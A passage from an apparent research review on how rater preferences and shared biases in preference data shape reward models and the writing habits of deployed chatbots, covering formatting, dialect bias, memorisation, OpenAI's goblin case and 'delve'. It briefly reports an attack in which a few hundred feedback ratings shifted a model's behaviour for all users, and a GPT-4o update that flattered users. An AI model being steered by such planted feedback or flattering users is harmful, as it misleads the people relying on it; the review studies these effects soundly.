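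The ranking seems to be a real property of the data. When the researchers randomly split the busiest raters into two halves and estimated the spreads in each half, the two rankings of 31 features correlated at 0.77. The ranking also agrees with the Arena study described earlier, in which users differed more over formatting than over most other things.

A preference that 18% of raters hold falls between this report's definitions of an idiosyncratic preference and a shared bias. The model estimates how many raters depart from the trend and by how much, but it doesn't show that any of them has a preference unique to that person. A reward model trained on pooled ratings would mostly follow the majority here and favor lists.

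The preference for paragraphs also varied with age, education and gender. This is consistent with the findings that demographics predict individual ratings poorly, because a large dataset can reveal a reliable difference between group averages that is far too small to predict what a particular member of the group likes.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, extract preferences by a different route. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers according to a written list of principles. Their method starts from the judgements and works back to the principles:

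1. A language model reads individual preference pairs and proposes rules that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar rules.
3. It keeps one rule at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the researchers compare the results with the original labels.
5. They keep the rules that reproduced the most labels, after subtracting the ones each rule got wrong.

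Researchers test the finished list by checking whether a language model that follows it makes the same choices as the raters on new pairs. In one experiment, they reversed the labels in a set of ordinary human judgements, so that the worse answer was always marked as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels when judging by its own standards, and with 66% when given principles extracted from just 65 pairs.

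Findeis and colleagues also invented a rater who preferred cats to dogs, green to blue and lemon ice cream to raspberry. With only ten pairs for each taste, their method produced principles that improved the model's predictions. This is encouraging for the study of idiosyncratic preferences, since most people wouldn't choose an answer on these grounds, but artificial choices follow their rules far more consistently than real ones do. The researchers also applied the method to individual Arena users.

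By default, the method discards any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It would probably miss a rater's preference for the word "fewer", because few pairs of answers differ in that word. A researcher who suspected such a preference could lower the threshold or select the pairs in advance.

Movva and colleagues compared their method with the older Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's ten strongest preferences per dataset. After controlling for length, 43 of their method's 50 features were statistically significant predictors of choice, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method also did not identify Arena users' preference for headings and lists. Its principles tended to be broader than the features, such as answering with specifics. When the researchers put both sets into one regression, some features and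 some principles remained significant, so neither set was redundant.

### Correlation and cause

Neither method shows that a feature caused a choice. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability was associated with a 34-percentage-point drop in an answer's predicted win rate. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, so raters were apparently rejecting the answers for being off topic. Hostility to environmental concerns seems less likely, since three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

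A reward model can learn the association anyway. It might then penalise answers for discussing sustainability even when the subject is important to the question, which none of the raters had asked for.

The estimates for individual raters have the same weakness. A rater who seems to like paragraphs may actually like connected arguments, which suit paragraphs. Raters in Community Alignment also started their own conversations, so they saw different prompts. Someone who mostly asked for personal advice could appear to prefer paragraphs more than someone who asked for travel plans, even if both would make the same choices on the same pairs, so some of the measured variation between raters may come from what they asked. Showing every rater the same counterfactual pairs would remove both problems.

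### How many choices it takes to find one rater's taste

A power calculation, which estimates how much data a test needs, shows how valuable rater identities are. In the earlier example, 5% of raters chose "fewer" 90% of the time, and the pooled rate was 52%. To distinguish a rate $p$ from an even split, the number of independent choices needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

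The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For $p = 0.52$, the required sample is about 4,900 pairs in which one response uses "fewer", the other uses "less", and the two are otherwise equally good.

For a single rater who chooses "fewer" 90% of the time, the formula gives about ten pairs, but it is only approximate for such small numbers. An exact calculation gives twelve. With twelve pairs, this rater has an 89% chance of choosing "fewer" at least ten times. An indifferent rater will produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, less than 4% of the time.

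Testing many raters requires a stricter standard. Among 40 raters, one or two with no preference would probably pass the twelve-pair test by luck. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, each rater must label 22 pairs and pass only by choosing "fewer" at least 19 times. This takes 880 labels in total, less than a fifth of the number for the pooled test, and shows which raters have the taste. Searching through hundreds of possible tastes would require an even stricter standard.

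Suitable pairs are rare in ordinary data. If one pair in 500 differed in this way, a rater would have to label 6,000 pairs to supply twelve useful choices. The busiest HH-RLHF raters may have labelled about that many, if their share of the work stayed the same across the dataset's roughly 160,000 comparisons. The pooled test would need almost 2.5 million comparisons, about 15 times the size of the dataset. In practice the answers would also differ in quality, which would add variation and increase the number of comparisons needed in both cases.

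If a developer discards rater identities, even an enormous dataset may not reveal a personal preference that a short questionnaire would. The developer also can't test a reward model on raters excluded from its training data, measure how much of the data came from one person, or check whether a dissenting label is consistent with that person's other choices.

Published preference datasets often lack the information needed to study individual raters. Of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, only Community Alignment had enough labels from identified raters to test predictions for individuals, and even it had too few labels per person to estimate many preferences at once. HelpSteer2's publishers originally released it with the raters' scores already combined and the pairs with the most disagreement removed, as Zhang and colleagues note.

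A preference dataset can record which rater made each judgment without exposing anyone's name. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* points out that a non-identifying number for each rater is enough, and that including it only makes visible what was already part of how the data was produced.

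## Training experiments that follow a preference from labels to model behaviour

Associations in preference data don't show how a preference expressed in only a few labels will affect a reward model. To find out, researchers have to change the labels, train a model on the changed set and compare it with one trained on the original set. A few have done this, but with artificial preferences and random errors rather than a real person's habits.

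### A hundred consistent pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of a small, consistent minority. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose answers GPT-4 had scored, and deleted the examples that contained the format they planned to test. They then collected answers with lists or bold text, made a copy of each without the formatting, and labelled the formatted version as preferred. They mixed a small number of these pairs into the dataset, trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and tested the model on 200 pairs built the same way.

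The table gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the formatted version higher. Each result comes from adding pairs for one format only.

| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | Approximate number | Lists | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% | 88% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | 79.5% | not tested |

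After training on about 100 pairs, a model that had been indifferent to lists preferred them 71.5% of the time, and the next 900 pairs added only eight percentage points. The preference for bold text grew more slowly at first, from 57.5% to 61%, which could be chance with only 200 test pairs. The later rise to 88% is too large to be chance.

These percentages count how often the formatted answer scored higher, by any margin. A reward model that gave every list a bonus of just 0.08 would reach 100% on this test, so the results show that the model learned the preference but don't show how strong it was.

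If 40 raters had shared the 71,600 pairs equally, each would have labelled about 1,800. A rater who likes lists could easily see a hundred pairs in which only one answer has a list, since that is less than 6% of the rater's share. A rater who cares about the word "fewer" would see only about four pairs that differed in that word, if the rate were one in 500 as in the earlier calculation.

A reward model would also learn the preference less efficiently from a real rater's labels. The added pairs differed only in format, and every label favoured the same one. Ordinary answers differ in many ways, and even a rater who likes lists will sometimes choose plain text because it is more accurate. The researchers had also removed examples that might have taught the opposite preference, and GPT-4, not human raters, supplied the original judgements. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn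 a preference from very few consistent labels, but not how much one person's taste influences a reward model in practice.

Someone who sets out to influence a model can give ratings as consistent as these artificial pairs. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack in which a few hundred ratings, given through the ordinary feedback buttons, changed a model's behaviour for all users, even when the ratings were diluted with other people's feedback.

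### From the biased reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues next used their reward models to choose answers and to train language models. The simplest test was best-of-n sampling from a version of Llama 3 that already used a lot of formatting. With the reward model that had learned to reward both bold text and lists, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

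For the training tests they switched to a version of the model that almost never used bold text, and compared three methods:

- In offline direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on all these pairs at once.
- Iterative DPO used the same prompts in three rounds. The current policy wrote new answers for each round.
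- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, scored the policy's answers continuously during training.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

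The methods that kept collecting new answers increased bold text far more than offline DPO. Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99, compared with 12 for offline DPO. One likely reason is that the researchers replaced the reference model after every round. The KL penalty then penalized the policy only for moving away from the previous round's model, so the increases could compound. Three rounds that each multiplied the odds by about 4.6 would produce the total.

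It is less clear how much of the change came from the added pairs. In the best-of-n and offline DPO tests on the more heavily formatted model, using the baseline reward model, which was trained without them, also increased both formats, though usually by less. An earlier model, trained from the same starting point with a different reward model and no added pairs, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, so a policy can evidently acquire this habit without such pairs.

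Some of the apparent improvement in the last column of the table may be due to formatting. The column shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers. These win rates aren't adjusted for formatting, and when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs that differed only in bold text, it favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

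### Why random errors behave differently

Random errors have to be far more common to do much damage. In addition to the swapped-answer trials described earlier, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of its 160,800 labels. Wu used DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma 2, with two billion, and repeated each run three to five times. Wu measured accuracy on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels, and the reward margin, which is the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one.

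Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and reversing 32.6% halved it for Gemma, but accuracy barely changed. Reversing 10% of the labels, about 16,000 of them, lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. Accuracy fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

Random errors weaken every preference. If raters choose an answer with probability $p$, and a random share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed, the choice rate in the data becomes

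$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose raters choose one answer 94% of the time. If 16.3% of the labels are reversed, that answer appears to win only 80% of the time, and its lead in score falls from 2.75 to 1.37. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and this one still does. The small losses Wu found arise because a smaller lead is harder to estimate from a finite dataset.

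The formula also implies that the margin should halve by the time 25% of labels are wrong, whatever the value of $p$. Gemma's margin had not halved by then, so its scores can't have matched the choice rates exactly.

Unlike random errors, a consistent taste creates a preference where there was none. In the running example, the 5% of raters who prefer "fewer" raise the rate at which it is chosen from 50% to 52%. Reversing a random 10% of all labels would lower that rate only to 51.6% and shrink the score gap from 0.08 to 0.064. Random errors therefore weaken the effect of the taste without removing it, and they weaken the effect of real differences in quality at least as much.

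Accuracy is also a poor way to detect a reward model's consistent preference for a style. Zhang and colleagues found that in each of the four categories of RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, at most 1.5% of pairs had bold text in only one answer. In the chat category, the bold answer in these pairs was always correct, so a preference for bold text would have raised a reward model's score.

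The reward models in *Diverging Preferences* kept a wide score gap between the two responses in disputed pairs, even when they were trained on every rater's label separately. In principle, disagreement between raters should narrow this gap, as random errors do.

Random errors can also make a shared bias more prominent. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With 50% reversed, the model still tended to rank longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39), which must have come from the starting model or the training process rather than the labels.

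The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both models lost nearly all of their reward margin, but they kept most of it when the 30% with the largest margins were reversed. Wu suggests that close pairs supply much of what a reward model learns, but did not test this. Personal taste also has the most influence on a rater's choice in close pairs, although no individual rater could reverse 30% of a large dataset.

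Finally, Wu used the damaged reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded the choices with the model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress. Because the grading model shares any biases in the original labels, the test measures how much of the original signal was lost, not how much worse the answers were for users.

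### Shared biases that nobody planted

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference datasets, with no artificial pairs added. They tested each of the five features named earlier, from length to vagueness, on 100 questions. To make a counterfactual pair, a language model rewrote an answer to add the feature and then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than one of them with the original answer, helps cancel out effects of the rewriting itself.

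On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. It was lowest for lists, at around 15%, because people favoured the lists about as much as the models did.

For sycophancy, the models and the people chose the flattering answer at similar rates, but their choices differed on about 41% of pairs. A reward model can therefore match how often people prefer flattery overall and still reward it in conversations where they prefer the other answer.

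The researchers looked for the source of these biases in the 2,500 training examples described earlier. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify slight imbalances in their training data. The models' strong preference for jargon on these pairs is weak evidence for this, because a model that had learned the 54.4% rate exactly would give jargon a small bonus and so score it higher whenever nothing else differed. The models' disagreement with people is stronger evidence. In the training data, jargon may have accompanied something that raters did want, such as expert detail, and the reward model may have learned to reward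 the jargon itself. The two groups of people may also have had different tastes.

All these results concern shared biases. The analysis also compares finished models with their training data, so, unlike the list experiment, it can't show that the imbalance caused the bias.

### When the standard penalises a dialect

A standard of correct grammar that most raters share can disadvantage people who speak differently. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that, for example, lets speakers leave out the verb "is". They took 1,843 RewardBench prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and automatically translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked.

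Every reward model was less accurate at picking the better answer after the text was translated from mainstream English into African American Language. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, with drops ranging from one to seven points, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher than the answer "1234" in mainstream English, but scored "1234" higher in African American Language.

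All 17 models also scored the mainstream English answers higher on average than their translations into African American Language, even when the prompt was in African American Language. These scores would encourage a policy to reply in mainstream English to someone who hadn't used it.

Text written by people produced mixed results. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 passages, most of them tweets, that people had translated into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the original higher, and two showed no clear preference. These passages had no prompts and didn't resemble a chatbot's answers, so the scores may be less meaningful. But the automatic translations may have contained oddities that any reader would dislike. Speakers rated the naturalness of one of the two translation methods at only 3 out of 5, and one translated answer misspelled "upload" as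 "uploat".

The study doesn't establish where the bias comes from. Preference datasets contain little African American Language, which could explain part of the lost accuracy. A reward model also inherits associations from the language model it starts as. Raters' ideas of correct grammar are another possible source. Far more raters are likely to mark down a missing "is" than to insist on "fewer" instead of "less", in which case pooling their labels would preserve the penalty for the missing "is".

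Rewarding responses in African American Language isn't a simple remedy either. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

### What reward models memorise about their raters

A reward model can also fit a person's choices by memorising them, without learning a taste that it could apply to new answers. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this with PRISM and with English conversations from about 770 users in Community Alignment. In both datasets, users rated answers to their own prompts. For each dataset, the researchers trained the same small model 25 times, leaving out a different selection of users each time. Every preference pair was in the training data for 20 of these runs and absent from the other five. A pair's memorisation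 score is

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair left out}\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice. A high score means that the model predicts the choice well only after seeing it.

The researchers then looked for features that predicted this score. In Community Alignment, information about the user was the second most important group of features, mainly because of people with no more than a secondary education. The models predicted these users' choices much worse when those users were absent from training. Their English and topics didn't differ from other users', but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment that aimed to include less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised a trace of how users were recruited. The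 models never received information about users directly, so they must have picked up this trace from the prompts and choices.

This isn't good evidence that the models learned a taste common to the second wave. When a run left out one member of that wave, most of the others normally remained in the training data. If they had shared a distinctive taste, the model could have learned it from them and used it to predict the missing person's choices. It didn't, which suggests that many of the choices were particular to one person or one pair, or were erratic. A model can memorise an accidental click as easily as a sincere choice, so memorisation doesn't rule out erratic choices. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that memorisation varied much more among a single user's pairs than between users.

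In PRISM, user information mattered only modestly, and much less than which of the 21 language models had written the answers. The reward models had learned to favour the style of some of these language models, and they had to memorise the cases in which a user preferred an answer from a less popular model.

The reward models readily applied a preference for longer and more complex answers to new pairs. When a user had chosen the simpler answer, the models tended to predict that choice well only if they had trained on that pair. This suggests that a reward model may learn an idiosyncratic preference that conflicts with a shared bias only as a set of memorised exceptions, which reduce the training loss but don't affect how the model scores new answers.

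Mild preferences may have even less effect. The models learned their training pairs best when users had expressed a strong preference. Training helped less on pairs with small differences in rating, which a slight personal taste could produce.

These are associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues caution that they don't show how the models work internally. To study memorisation, the researchers trained the models for three times as long as necessary, so a reward model in normal use would probably memorise less. A smaller set of runs with a three-billion-parameter model, three times the size of the original, gave similar results.

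### Changing one rater's labels

No published experiment appears to have changed one identified rater's labels and followed the effect through a reward model to a policy. Some studies come close by training on data that identify the raters.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) used a dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts that records which worker made each comparison. The researchers simulated conflicting preferences for the ten busiest workers, with seven in the majority and three in the minority. The majority accounted for 71% of the 23,299 training comparisons. A larger version had 26 workers in the majority and 14 in the minority. In both versions a sizeable minority shared a preference, so neither tested an idiosyncratic one.

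*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) trained personalised reward models on the real choices of the five busiest workers in the same dataset. It used an equal number of comparisons from each but didn't alter any worker's labels to see what would change.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on real people's preferences, then had some of those people try the models. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. A second version also learned a short sequence of numerical inputs for each person, which adjusted its answers to fit that person's ratings. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned and talked to both versions, an ordinary Llama model, and one that received a written description of the user, without knowing which was which.

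Participants preferred the two models trained on PRISM ratings to the others, but the personalised version was only marginally better than the pooled one. Training on the ratings also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to build a relationship with the user. People in general rewarded these traits, so the clearest changes in behaviour came from shared biases.

The small benefit of personalisation doesn't prove that individual tastes are weak. PRISM has about 46 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn from, and people's tastes may have changed in two years. The pooled model may also have partly adapted to individuals, because people's preferences are partly linked to the kinds of question they ask, as Kirk and colleagues point out.

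A direct test would need a dataset that identifies its raters. Researchers could relabel one prolific rater's pairs to follow a single rule, such as always choosing the answer without a list, and train reward models on the original and relabelled data. They would need several runs of each, because even models trained on identical labels differ by chance. When Wu compared single models, a standard statistical test detected 10% random errors only 64% of the time, and one rater in an evenly divided pool of 40 supplies only 2.5% of the labels. Testing on counterfactual pairs would make the comparison more sensitive. Training a policy on each reward model would show whether the rater's preference affected the answers users see.

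## Writing habits of deployed models and their traced causes

Researchers can also start with a habit that users have noticed in a finished model and look for its cause. Outsiders rarely make much progress because the developer holds most of the records. In the best-documented case, OpenAI investigated its own models after they began to mention goblins far too often.

### How the goblins spread

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the first clear signs that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins more often appeared in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

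Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Users who chose "Nerdy" got a model with standing instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The instruction to be playful explains part of this difference.

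OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The answers could differ in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured playful answers in general, which happened to use these words more often, but the model could learn the habit either way.

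OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. The formula given earlier for the ideal policy treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict this spread to other answers.

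The habit could also pass to the next model through supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. OpenAI reused some of the earlier model's answers as samples, including answers that mentioned goblins. It found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

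In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

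OpenAI does not attribute the reward to individual human raters or explain why it favoured creatures. The case does show how a narrow preference spreads once a reward contains it, and a rater's taste could presumably spread in the same ways. If the raters who prefer "fewer" mostly judged requests to edit a text, the habit might still appear in answers to other requests. Deleting their labels later would not remove it from model-written examples that the developer had already reused.

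Ordinary comparisons are also poorly suited to catching such habits. OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and a rater who sees one pair at a time can't tell that the model has used the same joke in a hundred other answers. Wilkins, citing a report in *Wired*, describes another habit that raters may miss for the same reason. In Chinese, ChatGPT often tells users "I will catch you steadily", a phrase that signals willingness to talk and might seem kind until a user has read it many times.

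### A reward based on users' votes

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

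The thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes came from users in general, so this was a shared bias. It is uncertain how much this bias contributed to the model's fault, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought each might have played a part. Before the release, some expert testers felt that something was wrong with the model, but a trial with a small group of users looked good. OpenAI judged such trials partly by the same votes, so the trial could easily have missed a fault that the votes had encouraged.

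### "Delve" and the raters' English

A popular theory is that raters caused ChatGPT's overuse of "delve". Willison summarises the journalist Alex Hern's 2024 version in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. AI companies often hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary, and those raters may have rewarded the words they would use themselves. This would be a bias that the raters shared, even if few of the model's users did.

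In *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts in PubMed for words that had become much more common since 2020 for no obvious reason. They kept the 21 words that GPT-3.5 also used significantly more often than human authors. One of them, "delves", had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words by 2024.

They then looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples of English from many countries. The words were not especially common in any national variety. Most of these samples contain only about a million words, though, which is too few to estimate reliably how often a word as rare as "delve" is used.

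Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian as in US English, but the Nigerian figure rests on only five occurrences. Chooi also used a natural experiment. Scale AI closed its rating platform in Nigeria between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If Nigerian raters were the main source of "delve", Llama 3.1 should use it less than Llama 2.

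It used the word slightly more, 12 times in about 244,000 words compared with 7 times in 224,000. Chooi instead compared each model with its own base version, the model before assistant training. "Delve" became eight times as common in Llama 2 and six times as common in Llama 3.1, which fits the theory a little better. But the base version of Llama 2 had used the word only once and that of Llama 3.1 only twice, and Chooi considers the counts too small for a firm conclusion.

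Chooi's broader comparison gives the theory more support. Assistant training moved Llama 2's two-word phrases closer to Nigerian English but moved Llama 3.1's further from it. Llama 2 also tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's", and formal Nigerian English likewise avoids contractions.

However, Chooi has no record of Nigerian raters working on Llama 2, and infers that they did from Meta's likely use of Scale AI. The two models' training may also have differed in other ways, and the texts representing each country were of different kinds. Phrases typical of the US sample included "I was" and "and then", which may reflect storytelling or conversation more than nationality.

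### Do raters prefer the overused words?

In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2, one from before assistant training and one from after, continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. Its training had included preference learning, but also other steps that could have contributed to the difference.

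The researchers next tested whether people prefer such words. They had Llama write many 100-word abstracts from the same notes, then built 30 pairs in which one abstract had far more of the favoured words. They recruited 400 people from countries where raters often live, 90% of them in Africa, and excluded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants made 4,039 choices and picked the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

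Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rate implies a score gap of 0.10, about the same as the 0.08 that two people in a pool of 40 produced in the "fewer" example. A bias this small could therefore change a model's vocabulary. However, the evidence for the bias is weaker than it looks, because the main statistical test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 of them and all the choices concerned the same 30 pairs.

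A second analysis allows for this, but it tests the rate against zero instead of the relevant value, 50%. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes an even split. Juzek and Ward describe the variation between participants as low to moderate and did not examine who preferred which words.

This experiment also can't explain "delve", because the researchers removed every abstract that contained any of the 21 words from their first study. They had reason to think people had come to dislike "delve". In a small experiment for that first study, participants in India compared abstracts with and without the overused words. When the version with those words had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. However, GPT-3.5 had to include particular words in these abstracts, which may have made them worse.

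Regional English therefore has little support as the explanation for "delve", although the evidence is too thin to rule it out. Juzek and Ward suggest two other possibilities. One is that raters, who tend to be young, were ahead of a wider change in usage, since nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The other is that hurried raters treat an impressive word as a sign of quality, whatever variety of English they speak.

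These explanations are also getting harder to test on new raters, because a rater who likes "delve" today may have picked it up from a model. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words typical of ChatGPT, including "delve", abruptly became more common in unscripted podcast conversation after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a short chat with a chatbot led participants to start using its words.

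### "Not X, but Y"

Another often-mocked habit is rejecting one idea to introduce a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The example comes from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), which compares three Claude models with human writers. In speeches, the models used such constructions 33.5 times per 10,000 words, while people used them 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used them much less than people did. Boggia thinks the most likely cause is that raters like confident prose, but acknowledges that this is an inference. The study did not include a base model for comparison, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of genres tested.

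In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tracked the Mandarin version of this construction through several stages of training. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers. About half of the examined uses were correct but unnecessary. In such cases, three of five reward models scored "not X, but Y" higher than the same content in the order "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth favored it less strongly, and the fifth favored the reversed order.

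They also examined models whose developers publish versions from different training stages. In all five model families, the construction became more common after supervised fine-tuning. In the two families with a published version from after direct preference optimisation, it then became even more common. In those two families' preference data, chosen answers were 15% and 27% more likely than rejected ones to contain it. Preference labels may therefore have strengthened the habit, but they can't be its only source, because the construction had already become more common before that stage. The analysis pools all the labels, so any preference it reveals is shared.

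The models that outsiders can study in this way rarely used the construction. Ten of the 12 published versions used it at most about half as often as human writers. It was common in the commercial models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

### Tracing a habit to particular raters

Peng and colleagues propose a controlled test of whether preference data cause the habit. Researchers would train several copies of a model from the same starting point and on the same data, except that for some copies they would edit the pairs containing the construction. To trace a habit to particular raters, they would also need to know who supplied each label. The table lists the main evidence needed.

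| Evidence | What it would show | What developers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model from before and after each training stage | When the habit appeared | Some open developers release them; commercial developers generally don't |
| Preference labels with a number for each rater | Which raters favour the feature | Some research datasets include them; the companies discussed here have not released them for their deployed chatbots |
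| Scores from the original reward model on counterfactual pairs | Whether training rewarded the feature | Open reward models allow this test; OpenAI gave only summary figures for the goblin reward |
| Records of other rewards and reused answers | Whether the habit had another source | OpenAI described some of these for the goblins |
| Models retrained without the suspected raters' labels | Whether those labels caused the habit | No published example appears to exist |

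The last test needs a comparison group, because removing any labels can change a model. In the "fewer" example, with β at 0.1, removing the two raters who care about the word should reduce the policy's use of it from 69% to 50%, while removing two indifferent raters should leave it at about 70%. As in the relabelling test, each version would need several training runs. Researchers would also have to remove any examples written by earlier models with the same habit.

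Open developers come closest to making it possible to trace these habits to their causes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses public versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Comparing these versions shows at which stage a habit appears, but not which raters, if any, encouraged it. For commercial models, Juzek and Ward note that the major companies conceal the details of how they collect human feedback, and that many of the datasets are not public.

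## Tests of methods that act on raters and labels

Outsiders can rarely trace a model's habit to a particular rater. Developers can intervene much earlier, because they choose the raters, write their instructions and keep the labels. They have published little evidence on how well such interventions limit the influence of individual raters' tastes, and most of it concerns raters as a group.

### Choosing and instructing raters

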